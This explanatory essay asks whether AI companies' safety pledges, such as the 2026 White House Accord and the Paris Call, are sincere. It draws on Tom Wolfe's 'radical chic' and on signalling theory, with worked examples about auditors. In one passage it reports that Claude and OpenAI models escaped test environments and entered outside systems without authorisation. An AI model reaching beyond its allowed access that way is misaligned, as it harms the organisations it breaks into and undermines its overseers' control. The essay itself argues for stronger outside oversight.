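# Radical chic and AI safety pledges: telling a status display from a commitment

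## What AI safety pledges are and why people doubt them

An AI safety pledge is a public promise by an artificial intelligence (AI) company about its own conduct, with no legal force of its own. On 29 September 2026, leaders of the largest American AI companies met President Donald Trump at the White House, and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia) signed a pledge called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for all AI. What can an outsider learn from such a signature?

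Even the people involved described the accord differently. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding" and likened it to a constitution. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and the industry's best-known advocate of slowing down, signed it and then told reporters that it was only "a start". Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the agreement creates no new regulatory requirements, though the signatories acknowledged that laws might eventually follow.

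### Endorsements, pledges and commitments

Companies and governments call almost any signed text a "commitment," including some that contain no promises, so it is hard to judge how much any one signature means.

An endorsement is a public statement that a cause is good, and it promises no particular conduct. The clearest AI example is the *Statement on AI Risk*, a 22-word sentence that the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, released in May 2023. The signatories agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 researchers and executives signed, according to IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they’re ushering in ‘risk of extinction’* (2023), among them Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Signing did not commit the executives to limit their companies' training budgets.

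Altman had criticised an earlier open letter, which asked for a six-month moratorium on the next generation of systems, because it lacked technical nuance about where a pause was needed. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* (2023) remarked that the new letter's 22 words hardly contain more nuance. Perhaps Altman found the new letter easier to sign because it asked for nothing. It is also possible that he sincerely thought the pause was badly specified, a problem that a one-sentence statement of priorities avoids. The Center for AI Safety did not need promises for its purpose, which was to create "common knowledge" so that people who took the most severe risks seriously could see how many others did too.

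A pledge goes further, because the signatory can break it. In July 2023 seven companies told the White House that they would, among other things, have people inside and outside the company attack their models in search of dangers, a practice known as red teaming. A company that skipped the testing would have broken its pledge. *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, identifies no enforcement terms in the announcement. It does point out that the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, has previously treated a company's failure to keep certain public promises as a possible deceptive practice. So a pledge has no legal force of its own, but existing laws may give it a little.

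In the study of bargaining, a commitment is a promise or act that makes it harder or more expensive to behave otherwise later. The accord may yet produce commitments of this kind. The six companies agreed that an independent outside auditor should assess whether their safety controls work. On 3 December, company leaders and the chairs of Trump's AI task force set deadlines for four of the accord's goals. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting the news site Semafor, describes it as a "nonbinding accord". *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) gives 31 December as the deadline for hiring auditors. The deadline is still only a pledge, although anyone can check in January whether the companies met it. A signed contract with an auditor who has access to the staff and a line to the board would constrain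 a company more, because the auditor would see if it relaxed its controls. But if management can end the contract quietly or keep the findings to itself, the company has given up very little.

Some acts are expensive but not binding. Around the time of the accord, Altman said OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". That would be a real sacrifice for most companies. But Basu also noted that OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, which makes the delay less of a sacrifice, and OpenAI can end the delay whenever it likes.

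### Five public statements, 2023 to 2026

These are the texts that come up most often in arguments about the sincerity of AI developers:

- **30 May 2023:** the Statement on AI Risk, an endorsement by researchers and executives.
- **21 July 2023:** the White House voluntary commitments, from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.
- **May 2024:** the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which developers made at the AI Seoul Summit.
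- **29 September 2026:** the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, between six companies and the US president.
- **9 November 2026:** the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, from companies and governments that France brought together.

Each text after the first is at least partly a pledge. The Paris Call mixes endorsements of concerns with pledges. In the full text, which appears in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers "acknowledge" the risk that people will strip the safeguards out of models, and they "commit" to build mechanisms for shutting their models down. In the French presidency's version, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories name the Seoul commitments among the groundwork for their text.

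Only Anthropic and OpenAI appear on all three company lists, from July 2023, September 2026 and November 2026. Google and Meta signed at the White House but not in Paris, and Microsoft did the reverse. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the United States and China did not sign in Paris either, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion. The absences are hard to interpret, since a company may stay away because it rejects the promise, dislikes the host, or intends to keep the promise but sees no use in the ceremony.

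Published versions of the Paris statement differ on who signed it and what it said. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies, and notes that the statement "remains open to new endorsements". A day later the Dutch government published a list of nine countries and nine companies. Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom had been added, and the developer Sakana AI was no longer listed. In the Canadian version the signatories call for quick results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management, while the French and Dutch versions add "verification". There may be a mundane explanation, such as an official posting an earlier draft, but verification is the item a sceptic would care about most.

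### What outsiders cannot see

People have to guess whether a company means its safety pledge because they can't see inside the company. A developer knows which dangers its testers found, who on the staff objected to a release, and what management intends to do when a safeguard would delay a product. The public sees only the product and what the company chooses to publish about it. Economists call this an information asymmetry. People with less information have to rely on signals, which are observable things that stand in for what they can't observe. The value of a signal depends a good deal on how hard it would be to fake.

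On the day of the accord, while Altman was giving the keynote at an OpenAI event, Basu recounts, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Some people inside the company had therefore long known about the warnings and the response to them. During those months, people reading OpenAI's public promises could not distinguish them from the promises of a company that had acted on its warnings.

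Much of what the public knows about such incidents comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without authorisation. Mascellino wrote that OpenAI and Meta have also disclosed testing incidents. That account does not mention Google, xAI or Nvidia, which may have had no comparable incident, looked less hard for one, or kept quiet. The number of reported incidents is therefore a poor test of sincerity, because companies look worse for reporting them.

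A company's intentions are harder to check than its practices. A competent auditor can find out whether a safety control works today, but not whether the board will keep it in two years' time, when a rival has a better model and the control is holding up a release. The executives who sign may not know either, and some will have left by then. This is a reason to care less about whether signatories are sincere when they sign, and more about whether signing changes what the company can easily do afterwards.

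In many industries inspectors check on manufacturers, so the public need not take their word for much. The White House accord does not provide for government inspectors at the six companies. The Federal Trade Commission might pursue a company that broke its promise, but it would first have to find out. Governments that signed in Paris did commit to offer whistleblowers secure and confidential channels, which would help with the kind of warning that the Times reported if employees use them.

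### Who doubts the pledges, and on what grounds

Many Americans distrust the companies. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 17 to 20 September 2026 in which 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development. The pollsters asked about the companies' efforts in general, before the accord existed, so the answers cannot show whether the signing reassured anybody.

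Some critics doubt the signatories' good faith. As early as 2023, Fast Company Middle East's *What is the real point of all these letters warning about AI?* relayed suspicions about the executives who had signed the extinction statement. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, objects to self-regulation itself. Hardin (2026), in *White House working group on AI*, quotes his view that "Big Tech cannot self-regulate", a response to news that the White House was considering government oversight of testing before release. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the Paris Call lacks teeth, and Stanciuc noted that it contains no shared risk limits. Proof that the signatories were sincere would answer neither Aguirre's objection nor Stanciuc's.

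One reason people doubt the signatories' good faith is what they stood to gain. With the chief executives standing behind him on the White House driveway, Trump took reporters' questions for about half an hour and repeated his support for building data centres quickly, which the companies need. Greg Brockman, who signed for OpenAI, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million to a political committee aligned with Trump in 2025. Jensen Huang of Nvidia told the gathering that "safety is how trust is earned", and trust is worth a great deal to a company that sells AI. In the same week, the press obtained Anthropic's draft prospectus for its own share sale. Basu wrote that the company used it to set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and to warn investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

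These facts look worse together than separately. Companies that sell shares have to tell investors about risks, and an executive can be frightened of a technology and still want to profit from it. But the facts do show that signing required little of companies and brought immediate rewards, so a company with no interest in safety would also have had reason to sign.

### The comparison with radical chic

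In 1970 the journalist Tom Wolfe described a fundraiser for the Black Panthers at the conductor Leonard Bernstein's Manhattan apartment. He used the term "radical chic" for fashionable people adopting radical causes partly for the social prestige. The question is whether AI developers sign safety pledges in a similar way, welcoming the prestige even though their concern may well be sincere.

Wolfe's phrase about high society has already been applied to companies. In 2020 The American Conservative's *‘Radical Chic’* used it to criticise corporate support for the Black Lives Matter movement. Its targets included the technology company Amazon, which had loudly endorsed the movement and whose chief executive, Jeff Bezos, claimed to be "happy to lose" customers who disagreed. The article also criticised Jamie Dimon, the head of the bank JP Morgan Chase, for kneeling for a photograph in front of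 a bank vault that he had not opened. The article is a polemic about racial politics, and its only evidence about anyone's motives is the gestures themselves. Radical chic is not an established theory of corporate promises, and applying it to AI safety pledges is an analogy.

The analogy is imperfect because AI developers make promises about their own products, some with dates attached. Bernstein's guests were taking up other people's cause, and nobody could later check whether they had lived up to it.

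## Tom Wolfe's account of radical chic

The guests at Leonard Bernstein's apartment had come to help the "Panther 21". In April 1969 police arrested members of the Black Panther Party, a socialist organisation that urged black Americans to arm themselves in self-defence. Prosecutors charged 21 of them with conspiring to kill police officers and to bomb department stores and other buildings in New York. By the following January the defendants had spent nine months in jail without a trial, and bail for many of them was as high as $100,000. According to Chisholm's *The Panther 21 Fundraiser and "Radical Chic"*, written with help from the Bernsteins' daughter Jamie, civil libertarians thought the government was jailing people for their politics.

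Wolfe was in the room, taking shorthand. His *Radical Chic*, about 25,000 words long, filled an entire issue of New York magazine in June 1970. It mixes reporting with social theory and a great deal of mockery, and the reporting has held up best.

### The evening of 14 January 1970

Felicia Bernstein, Leonard's wife, organised the evening. She had recently gone to a similar gathering at the home of the film director Sidney Lumet and his wife, Gail. There the wife of Lee Berry, one of the defendants, described how police had taken him, an epileptic, from his hospital bed to jail. The organisers handed each departing guest a sheet of paper asking them to promise money, sign an advertisement in the New York Times, or lend a home for another party, and Felicia Bernstein lent hers.

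About 90 people came to the 13-room duplex on Park Avenue. They included the film director Otto Preminger, the television presenter Barbara Walters, and Charlotte Curtis, who covered high society for the Times. Wolfe had seen an invitation on another journalist's desk and called the number on it. Robert Bay, one of the Panthers present, had been arrested 41 hours earlier and was out on bail.

Don Cox, the party's "field marshal", explained its ten-point programme, described its free breakfasts for children, and read aloud from the Declaration of Independence. Then Leon Quat, a defence lawyer, asked for gifts of $1,000 or more, and nobody spoke. An organiser passed him a note from Clarence Jones, who had not come, promising $7,500. Bernstein offered his fee for his next performance of the opera *Cavalleria Rusticana*. Preminger gave $1,000, and others gave $250 or $300 each. Chisholm puts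 the total at nearly $10,000. If that is right, roughly three quarters of the money came from Jones, and the total would have covered a tenth of one defendant's bail.

The guests applauded Cox but also questioned him. Bernstein asked him about threats against the lives of established black leaders. When Cox said that the community should take over businesses if their owners would not provide full employment, Bernstein asked how. Cox answered that nobody could draw up a blueprint for the future. Preminger disputed Cox's claim that the United States was the most repressive country in the world, and Walters asked whether there was any way out without violence. Cox could not see one under the present system.

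Wolfe thought a question from Richard Feigen summed up the evening. Feigen, a young art dealer in a tuxedo, had dropped in on his way to a reception at the Museum of Modern Art. He raised his hand, explained that he could not stay for everything Cox had to say, and asked, "who do you call to give a party?"

### Wolfe's explanation

Wolfe began with social rank. The United States has no hereditary class of great landowners, so in New York each new industry produced rich families who pushed aside the previous ones, about every twenty years. In the 1880s the Vanderbilts and the Goulds built the Metropolitan Opera because older families held all 18 of the fashionable boxes at the existing opera house. By the 1960s the new money came from communications and the media, and many of the newcomers were not Protestant, unlike those before them.

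Wolfe thought people with new money had two ways to show that they were not middle class. They could copy aristocrats, with grand houses and servants, or they could take up the manners of the poor, which a striver anxious about appearances would never dare to do. He called the second habit *nostalgie de la boue*, a nineteenth-century French phrase meaning "nostalgia for the mud". In Regency London, in the early nineteenth century, socialites wore the capes of coach drivers and cut their hair like prize fighters. In 1960s New York, socialites danced the twist and courted the Rolling Stones. Wolfe insisted that newcomers always used both methods together.

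They also needed publicity, and charity had long been a good way to get it. In 1897 the Bradley Martins, newcomers from upstate New York, held a ball that cost $400,000 and justified it as a way to help the poor by stimulating trade. Newspapers described the lace in detail. Time's *That Party at Lenny's*, a review published the same month as the essay, took the pursuit of publicity to be the core of Wolfe's explanation. In this account, publicity was the newcomers' short cut into Society, and in 1970 the best publicity came with a social conscience.

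This would explain a taste for charity balls, but Wolfe turned to politics to explain why hosts invited revolutionaries. Drawing on the sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset, he traced the left-wing sympathies of many Jewish newcomers to the historical hostility of right-wing parties towards Jews, which led even wealthy families to keep the politics of their poorer grandparents. In the late 1960s the movement against the Vietnam War, the black power movement and Robert Kennedy's support for striking Californian grape pickers all gained social prestige. At the same time, white socialites came to picture the leaders of the black movement in leather jackets rather than badly fitting suits. People could now express an old political conviction in a style that Society already admired.

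Wolfe thought radical chic followed two rules. The first was that romantic, rough styles were good and anything middle class, black or white, was bad, so supporters took up the causes of the grape workers, the Panthers and the American Indians. The second was that supporters must keep a proper address, proper decoration and servants, whatever the cause, which limited what they could give up for it.

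The rules conflicted over servants. A host could hardly have black servants in uniform offering drinks to the Black Panthers. In Wolfe's telling, nobody would seriously consider doing without servants, so hosts searched desperately for white ones. The Bernsteins already had a white South American staff, and friends called them for help finding white servants of their own.

Distance also made the three favoured groups easier to admire. At first they all had their headquarters some 3,000 miles from the East Side of Manhattan, which kept them out of their admirers' way. By January 1970 the Panthers no longer fitted this pattern, since the 21 defendants were accused of planning to bomb shops in New York. Wolfe allows for this change with the phrase "at the outset, at least", and the change may be one reason why the fashion was so fragile.

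Wolfe's neatest illustration is a young politician, Carter Burden, and his wife, Amanda. They owned a duplex above the East River and, according to gossip, had spent a million dollars decorating it. When they took up radical causes, they kept the duplex and paid rent on a second, smaller and scruffier apartment on Fifth Avenue at 100th Street. They could entertain militants from Harlem there, and the address made Burden eligible for a seat on the City Council, which he won.

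### Double-track thinking and the price of a gift

Wolfe wrote that it was pointless to argue about the sincerity of radical chic, because the basic impulse was unquestionably sincere. He described it as "double-track thinking". On one track, a person has an honest concern for the poor and is outraged when police drag a sick man out of hospital. On the other, the same person has an equally deep concern to live as New York Society expects, with a place in the country or by the shore from May to September. *Cry Wolf* (1971), a review of the book version in the magazine Partisan Review, remarked that Wolfe's narrator never doubts anyone's sincerity. Wolfe is being funny when he gives the weekend house the same moral weight as the hospital bed, but his argument depends on both concerns being equally deep.

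Wolfe's socialites believe in the causes they support, so they are not hypocrites, but a second concern decides which cause they choose, how they support it and how long they stay. Because Wolfe already grants that they care, proof of their sincerity does not refute his account, which has to be tested against their choices.

Wolfe made one such comparison himself, almost in passing. For years many of the same people had given to the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) and similar groups, which worked for civil rights through the courts and at hotel banquets. Wolfe had no doubt that this support was sincere, because these organisations "have never had much social cachet". A gift that brings no prestige cannot be made for prestige, but it can still be made out of habit, to please a friend on the committee, or for standing in some quieter circle, so the inference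 is weaker than his "no doubt" suggests. Nor does it show that the gifts to the Panthers were insincere. Both prestige and concern could encourage those gifts, so an observer cannot tell from the gifts alone how strong the concern was.

At the party, Quat apologised that he could not promise that gifts would be tax deductible, and the contributions came faster. Wolfe wrote that those words were magic to such an audience. The women who raised money for Friends of the Earth, which campaigned against coats made from leopards and other rare animals, ended their telephone calls by pointing out that the cheque would not be deductible. Its parent body, the Sierra Club, had lost its tax-deductible status when the government classed it as political, and one of the club's advisers joked that this had removed the guilt and brought the money rolling in.

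For a donor who pays tax at 50% on the last dollar earned, a $300 gift costs $150 if it is deductible and $300 if it is not. Losing the deduction doubles the cost, but the extra $150 matters little to somebody with a Park Avenue duplex. Theorists of costly signals ask who would find a signal too expensive, and hardly anyone in the room would have. An observer could therefore infer little from the gift except that the donor wanted more than a tax break. In Nieman Storyboard's *Annotation Tuesday! Tom Wolfe and radical chic*, an interview printed alongside the essay, Wolfe explained that the missing deduction was "part of the thrill" for the donors. He added that he had given to such causes too, and agreed with the interviewer that he had not done so for that reason.

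### When the fashion turned

Curtis's report appeared in the Times the next morning. It was not hostile, but newspapers elsewhere ran it on their front pages for readers to laugh at. Two days after the party, a Times editorial called the evening "elegant slumming" and complained that it mocked the memory of Martin Luther King, whose birthday the country had just observed.

The Bernsteins received hate mail after the party. The Jewish Defense League, a militant group formed to protect Jews in poor neighbourhoods, picketed their building because the Panthers backed the Arab states against Israel, an objection the hosts seem not to have foreseen. Wolfe quotes a Panther publication that had printed a poem wishing for the deaths of Jews. Concert audiences booed Bernstein, and the New York Philharmonic's archive holds letters from subscribers who wanted him to resign, in a folder listed as *Bernstein,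 Leonard* (1970). Daniel Patrick Moynihan, an adviser to President Nixon, cited the Bernsteins' party in a memo as a sign that the Panthers had become heroes to the middle class, and somebody leaked the memo to the Times.

On 24 January the Bernsteins met three other couples to decide what to do. Two of them, the Duchins and the Stantons, had already agreed to give parties for the Panthers. The group concluded that they were all "too exposed" to do the Panthers any good by giving parties, and that they should work through bodies such as the NAACP's legal defence fund. The Stantons gave a party for the Buddhists instead. Cheray Duchin, who had told Curtis how thrilled she was to meet her first Panther, turned her attention to leopards. Feigen also dropped his plans, citing the Panthers' support for the Palestinian group Al Fatah.

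Leonard Bernstein's conduct was less clear-cut. A news agency quoted him in London calling the Panthers "a bad lot", and he dismissed the story as nonsense the next day. He then released a statement that defended the defendants' legal rights and rejected the party's philosophy, including its talk of violence. This position was coherent and close to the one his wife, Felicia, had taken in a letter to the Times on the day of the editorial, though it can also be read as a retreat. She never disowned the meeting. Curtis also stood by her report, and wrote a second article vouching for the sincerity of Felicia Bernstein and others.

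Wolfe believed that a few more parties, given in open defiance of the critics, might have struck "an extraordinary counterblow" for the movement. Nobody gave them, which Wolfe thought was consistent with radical chic, because risking one's whole position for a cause would have broken its second rule.

The retreat to the NAACP fund fits either track. The hosts moved to the unfashionable organisation as soon as the fashionable one began to hurt them, as people who cared mainly about their standing would. But people who cared mainly about the defendants might have done the same, if they had concluded that more photographs of Panthers beside velvet curtains would make things worse. Wolfe did not report whether the hosts then gave the fund serious money, which would decide the matter.

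### Objections to Wolfe

Felicia Bernstein responded to the mockery before Wolfe published his account. In a letter to the Times, she wrote that she had invited people to hear about the civil liberties of men awaiting trial and to help pay for their defence, and that it was frivolous to report this as a fashionable event. Carnegie Hall's *The Social Activist*, by the historian Paul Boyer, likewise describes the evening as a fundraiser for the Panthers' legal defence rather than an endorsement of the Panthers.

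Her record supports her defence. Curtis's first report listed poor Chileans, emotionally disturbed children and a Greek boys' school among her earlier causes, none of which would have made anybody fashionable. By Wolfe's own reasoning about the NAACP, that counts as evidence of sincerity. The case also deserved her concern. Chisholm recounts that on 13 May 1971, after an eight-month trial, a jury took only a few hours to acquit the Panther 21 on every count, partly because it had emerged that undercover informants had infiltrated the party and instigated the bomb plot. Wolfe could reply that he had already called her a longtime supporter of civil liberties, and that the evening's discussion went well beyond bail to the ownership of industry. The defence succeeds for her, but her motives are no guide to Feigen's and reveal little about the season's other parties.

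Her husband is harder to judge. Brandeis University's *Leonard Bernstein and the FBI*, by the historian Stephen Whitfield, describes how Bernstein's politics hurt him when they were unfashionable. In 1950 CBS temporarily blacklisted him, and in 1953 the State Department refused to renew his passport until he expressed remorse for his associations. One of his biographers, Joan Peyser, told the Los Angeles Times (1994) that he would sign petitions for radical causes and then try to extricate himself when he saw any risk to his career. Both accounts fit the passport episode, in which he took the risk and then backed down.

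A more serious difficulty for Wolfe's account is that part of the backlash was not spontaneous. The Church Committee, a Senate inquiry into the intelligence agencies, recorded that in 1968 the FBI director, J. Edgar Hoover, had called the Panthers the greatest threat to the country's internal security. The bureau ran a covert programme against them. In 1980 lawyers for a former Panther obtained some of Hoover's memos, and newspapers reported that he had directed agents to discredit sympathisers, including Bernstein, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Effort to discredit blacks is charged to ex-FBI chief* (1980). That October, in a statement Newsweek later quoted, Bernstein blamed the bureau for floods of hate letters signed with fictitious names.

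Accounts of the FBI's role differ. Chisholm writes that Hoover's programme orchestrated the angry letters and that its operatives heavily infiltrated the pickets. After the release of 666 pages of files, The Independent reported more cautiously that Hoover had considered a smear campaign. Whitfield adds that the bureau opened files on guests whose names it found in the society columns and tried to plant gossip about Bernstein's homosexuality, which the press ignored. Some of the criticism was certainly genuine. The Forward describes a letter in which Will Maslow of the American Jewish Congress asked whether the defendants' right to a lawyer was really in danger and whether the Panthers would spend the money on the defence.

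The FBI's role limits what one can infer from the cancelled parties. Wolfe treated the withdrawal as the natural result of caring about status, but some of these people faced more than a loss of prestige. Cox later wrote that Felicia Bernstein met him in secret and told him of threats to the couple's lives. Someone who drops a cause after a death threat may have cared about it a great deal. Wolfe could not have known about the bureau's files in 1970, but he did not change his mind later. The critic Alex Ross raised the campaign in the New Yorker in December 2008, and Seldes (2009), a political biographer of Bernstein, reports that Wolfe's letter in reply called the episode "hysterically funny".

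Wolfe also told readers what the guests were thinking, which he could not know. When Cox talked about defending one's home, Wolfe wrote that every woman in the room pictured her husband hiding in the bathroom with the shower running. In the Nieman Storyboard interview he called this technique an "offstage narrator", a voice that speaks with the general mindset of the people in the scene. Sometimes he put the invented thoughts in quotation marks. His account of the Lumets' party included a remark that a Panther speaker was "a magnificent man" whose talk of burning buildings some fool might take seriously, which he presented as the party's most memorable quotation. Asked who said it, he replied that it was his way of expressing what people of that class thought, and that he could not pin it on one person.

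His general theory makes matters worse. He told the interviewer that people think about their social status in every conscious moment, except when they are in danger. If that were true, guests at an NAACP banquet would have been thinking about status too, and finding it at the Bernsteins' would reveal nothing special about radical chic. It makes sense to discard the monologues and keep what people did and said aloud, including Feigen's question, which can be understood without Wolfe's narration. Wolfe took down the dialogue in shorthand, Curtis's report independently confirms the argument between Bernstein and Cox, and several of the cancellations involve named people.

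The last objection is to how the phrase has been used since. Davis (2020), in *In Defense of 'Radical Chic'*, noted that Senator Tom Cotton had just used it in a newspaper article calling for troops against Black Lives Matter protesters, with a link to Wolfe's essay. Davis, an art critic, argues that ridiculing rich supporters let Wolfe belittle the black activists they supported without answering them. A Nixon aide wrote to congratulate Wolfe. Cox, in a memoir that Davis quotes, recalled that the party raised a decent sum toward bail and that Wolfe profited from other people's misery. Davis also thinks that being fashionable helps a cause, and his evidence is Moynihan's memo, which shows that the party had caught the White House's attention.

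Davis is right about the abuse, and the remedy is to judge a cause separately from its supporters' motives. The Panther 21 were entitled to a fair trial whether or not their hosts enjoyed the thrill, and the guests' motives had no bearing on the jury's verdict. Similarly, an executive's reasons for signing a warning about AI do not affect whether the warning is correct. But the misuse does not make the description false. Davis himself observes that Wolfe finally faulted the socialites for their inconstancy, and Cox thought much the same. When Felicia Bernstein asked Cox for help, he could only tell her that people should stand up and defend what they believe.

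### Features of the pattern

Sincerity does not belong on a list of the pattern's features, since Wolfe thought it was there all along. Leaving out everything that depends on his reading of minds, these are the features that an observer could look for in another place and time:

- The cause brings prestige in the circle whose opinion the supporters value, and duller organisations with similar aims bring much less.
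- Supporters keep whatever their own position rests on, as the Burdens kept their duplex.
- If the cause succeeded, the consequences would fall mostly on other people or far away.
- Supporters pay a cost that is small beside their means, and they make sure that others hear about it.
- People join because others in their circle have joined, sometimes before they know what the cause involves.
- When support starts to cost them standing, they drop it or move to a safer cause, even though nobody is threatening them with anything worse than embarrassment.

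## How signalling theory separates credible acts from cheap ones

The gifts at the Bernsteins' party revealed little about the givers. Economists have worked out what kind of act would have revealed more, starting with the case of people looking for work.

### Spence's model and the separating condition

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence imagined an employer who cannot see how productive applicants are before hiring them. Some applicants are worth 1 to the employer and others 2. Any of them can buy education, but an amount y costs the less productive applicants y and the more productive ones only y/2. In the model, education teaches nothing useful at work.

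Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a certain amount of education, y*, and 1 to everyone else. Reaching y* then raises an applicant's wage by 1. It costs the less productive applicants y*, so they will not study that long if y* is above 1. It costs the more productive only y*/2, so they will if y* is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the applicants perfectly. The employer later sees that the staff with more education are more productive, and so keeps the rule.

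In general, let V be the gain from being believed. A signal separates those who have a quality from those who lack it if it costs the first group less than V and the second group more than V. In the job market, V is the extra wage. For AI pledges, a developer is committed if it would give up profit to keep its safety promises, and V is whatever it gains when outsiders believe it is committed, such as lighter regulation or easier recruitment.

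A signal can fail even when it costs less for the people it is meant to identify. In Spence's example, education comes only in amounts of one or three units. Three units would cost the more productive applicants 1.5, which is more than the extra wage, while one unit would cost the others too little to keep them out. Nobody can then use education to signal productivity. Developers would face the same problem if their only options were to sign a statement or hand control of the company to a regulator.

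A signal can also reveal nothing because everyone sends it. Suppose half the applicants are of each kind, and the employer assumes that those without the education are worth 1 and those with it are worth 1.5 on average. Everyone will then get the education if it costs less than that 0.5 difference. Spence concludes that a job can have stable prerequisites that "convey no information". Economists call this pooling. A pledge that every company signs for fear of being the only one to refuse would work the same way.

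Spence's employer has a large advantage over people who read AI pledges, because it watches its staff at work and soon finds out whether its hiring rule was a good one. Outsiders rarely learn whether a developer gave up profit for safety, so they can go on trusting an uninformative signal, or ignoring a good one, for years. But a large AI company has a reputation to protect because it makes promises repeatedly to much the same audience, while Spence's applicants enter the market too seldom to have one.

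### When words are enough

Economists call a message cheap talk if it has no direct effect on anyone's payoff. Cheap talk can still be informative. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) describe a company with two jobs to fill, a demanding one that needs high ability and an undemanding one that an able person would do badly out of boredom. If the applicant, Sally, would enjoy only the job that suits her, the company can believe what she says about her ability, because a lie would land her in the wrong job.

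Now suppose that the demanding job pays more and nobody can easily monitor performance, so Sally wants it whatever her ability. She will claim high ability either way, so the company learns nothing from the claim. In *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, Wolitzky (2024) states that no informative outcome exists in a game where the sender always wants the same response.

Most real cases lie between these extremes. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, proved that when the two sides' interests differ a little, the informed side can still communicate, but only by saying which of a few broad ranges the truth lies in. The ranges get finer as the interests get closer.

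In an invented case, a developer knows how dangerous its new model is on a scale from 0 to 100, with every level equally likely. A regulator wants restrictions that match the danger, and the developer wants them 10 points lighter. The regulator cannot trust an exact figure, because the developer would understate it, but it can trust a choice between two vague reports, "lower risk" for anything up to 70 and "higher risk" for anything above. The regulator responds to each report with the average of its range, 35 or 85. A developer whose model is at exactly 70 wants restrictions of 60, which is 25 points from either response, so it has no preference between the reports. With a safer model it prefers to report lower risk. With a more dangerous one it prefers to admit higher risk, because 35 would be too far below the restrictions it wants. If the developer wanted restrictions 25 points lighter,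 the dividing line would move to 100 and the regulator would learn nothing from the reports.

"We take safety seriously" resembles Sally's claim in the version where she wants the better-paid job regardless. Every developer would like the public to believe it, whatever the developer plans to do, so such an endorsement alone should not change anyone's estimate of a company. Farrell and Rabin add that people lie less and question each other less than the theory predicts, so words alone probably have some influence in practice.

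### A pledge, an audit and some prestige

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it is worth 100 to a developer if outsiders believe it is committed. Signing a pledge costs 1 in lawyers' and executives' time, whether or not the developer is committed. Both kinds of developer therefore sign, and outsiders can't tell from the signature which kind they are dealing with.

Then outsiders ask for resident auditors, who would work inside the company and publish what they find. Accepting them would cost a committed developer 30, mostly in staff time, and an uncommitted one 150, because the auditors would expose the tests it had skipped. The committed developer would gain 70 overall and the uncommitted one would lose 50, so only committed developers accept. Acceptance is therefore a costly signal that separates the two types perfectly.

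Suppose that taking part also brings a status reward of 60, from the ceremony, the photograph with the president and the admiring coverage. Every developer that accepts auditors gets this reward, whether or not anyone believes its intentions are good. An uncommitted developer now gains 160 at a cost of 150, so it accepts too. Accepting auditors therefore no longer distinguishes committed developers from uncommitted ones, even though the auditors and the developers' characters are unchanged. Spence allowed for this possibility in a footnote, which says that education may bring other returns, "status for example", and that these should be added to the wage. With a status reward, the cost to the uncommitted has to exceed V plus the reward, which here means more than 160.

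But the signal still has some value, because V shrinks if uncommitted developers start to accept auditors and outsiders trust acceptance less. Say that outsiders begin by thinking that 40% of developers are committed, and that V is proportional to their confidence in a developer, reaching 100 at full confidence. If every developer accepted, outsiders' estimate would stay at 40% and V would be only 40. An uncommitted developer would then gain 40 plus 60, or 100, at a cost of 150, and would stop accepting. The process settles when V is 90, because 90 plus 60 equals the cost. At that point about 7% of uncommitted developers accept, and outsiders are right to be 90% confident that a developer who accepts is committed.

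The same calculation for larger rewards gives this:

| Status reward | Uncommitted developers who accept | Confidence in a developer that accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 50 or less | none | 100% |
| 60 | 7% | 90% |
| 80 | 29% | 70% |
| 100 | 67% | 50% |
| 110 or more | all | 40%, the same as before |

Prestige makes a demanding act less informative only gradually, so a small amount does little harm. The act becomes uninformative when the prestige reward reaches 110. The signature, which cost 1, was uninformative even without prestige.

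### How far one act should move an opinion

In practice, a few committed companies refuse to sign pledges and some uncommitted ones accept auditors, for reasons specific to their circumstances. An observer can still learn from an act by comparing how often each kind of company performs it and applying Bayes' theorem.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 40% chance that a developer is committed. Suppose also that 90% of committed developers sign a pledge, as do 60% of uncommitted ones. Out of 100 developers, 36 committed and 36 uncommitted ones sign, so a signature should raise the observer's belief from 40% to 50%. The other 4 committed developers and 24 uncommitted ones refuse, so a refusal should lower the belief to about 14%.

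If 80% of 40 committed developers and only 10% of 60 uncommitted ones accept auditors, then 32 committed developers and 6 uncommitted ones accept. Accepting auditors therefore raises the probability that a developer is committed from 40% to 84%. The size of the increase depends on the ratio between the two acceptance rates, which is 8 for auditors, compared with 1.5 for the signature.

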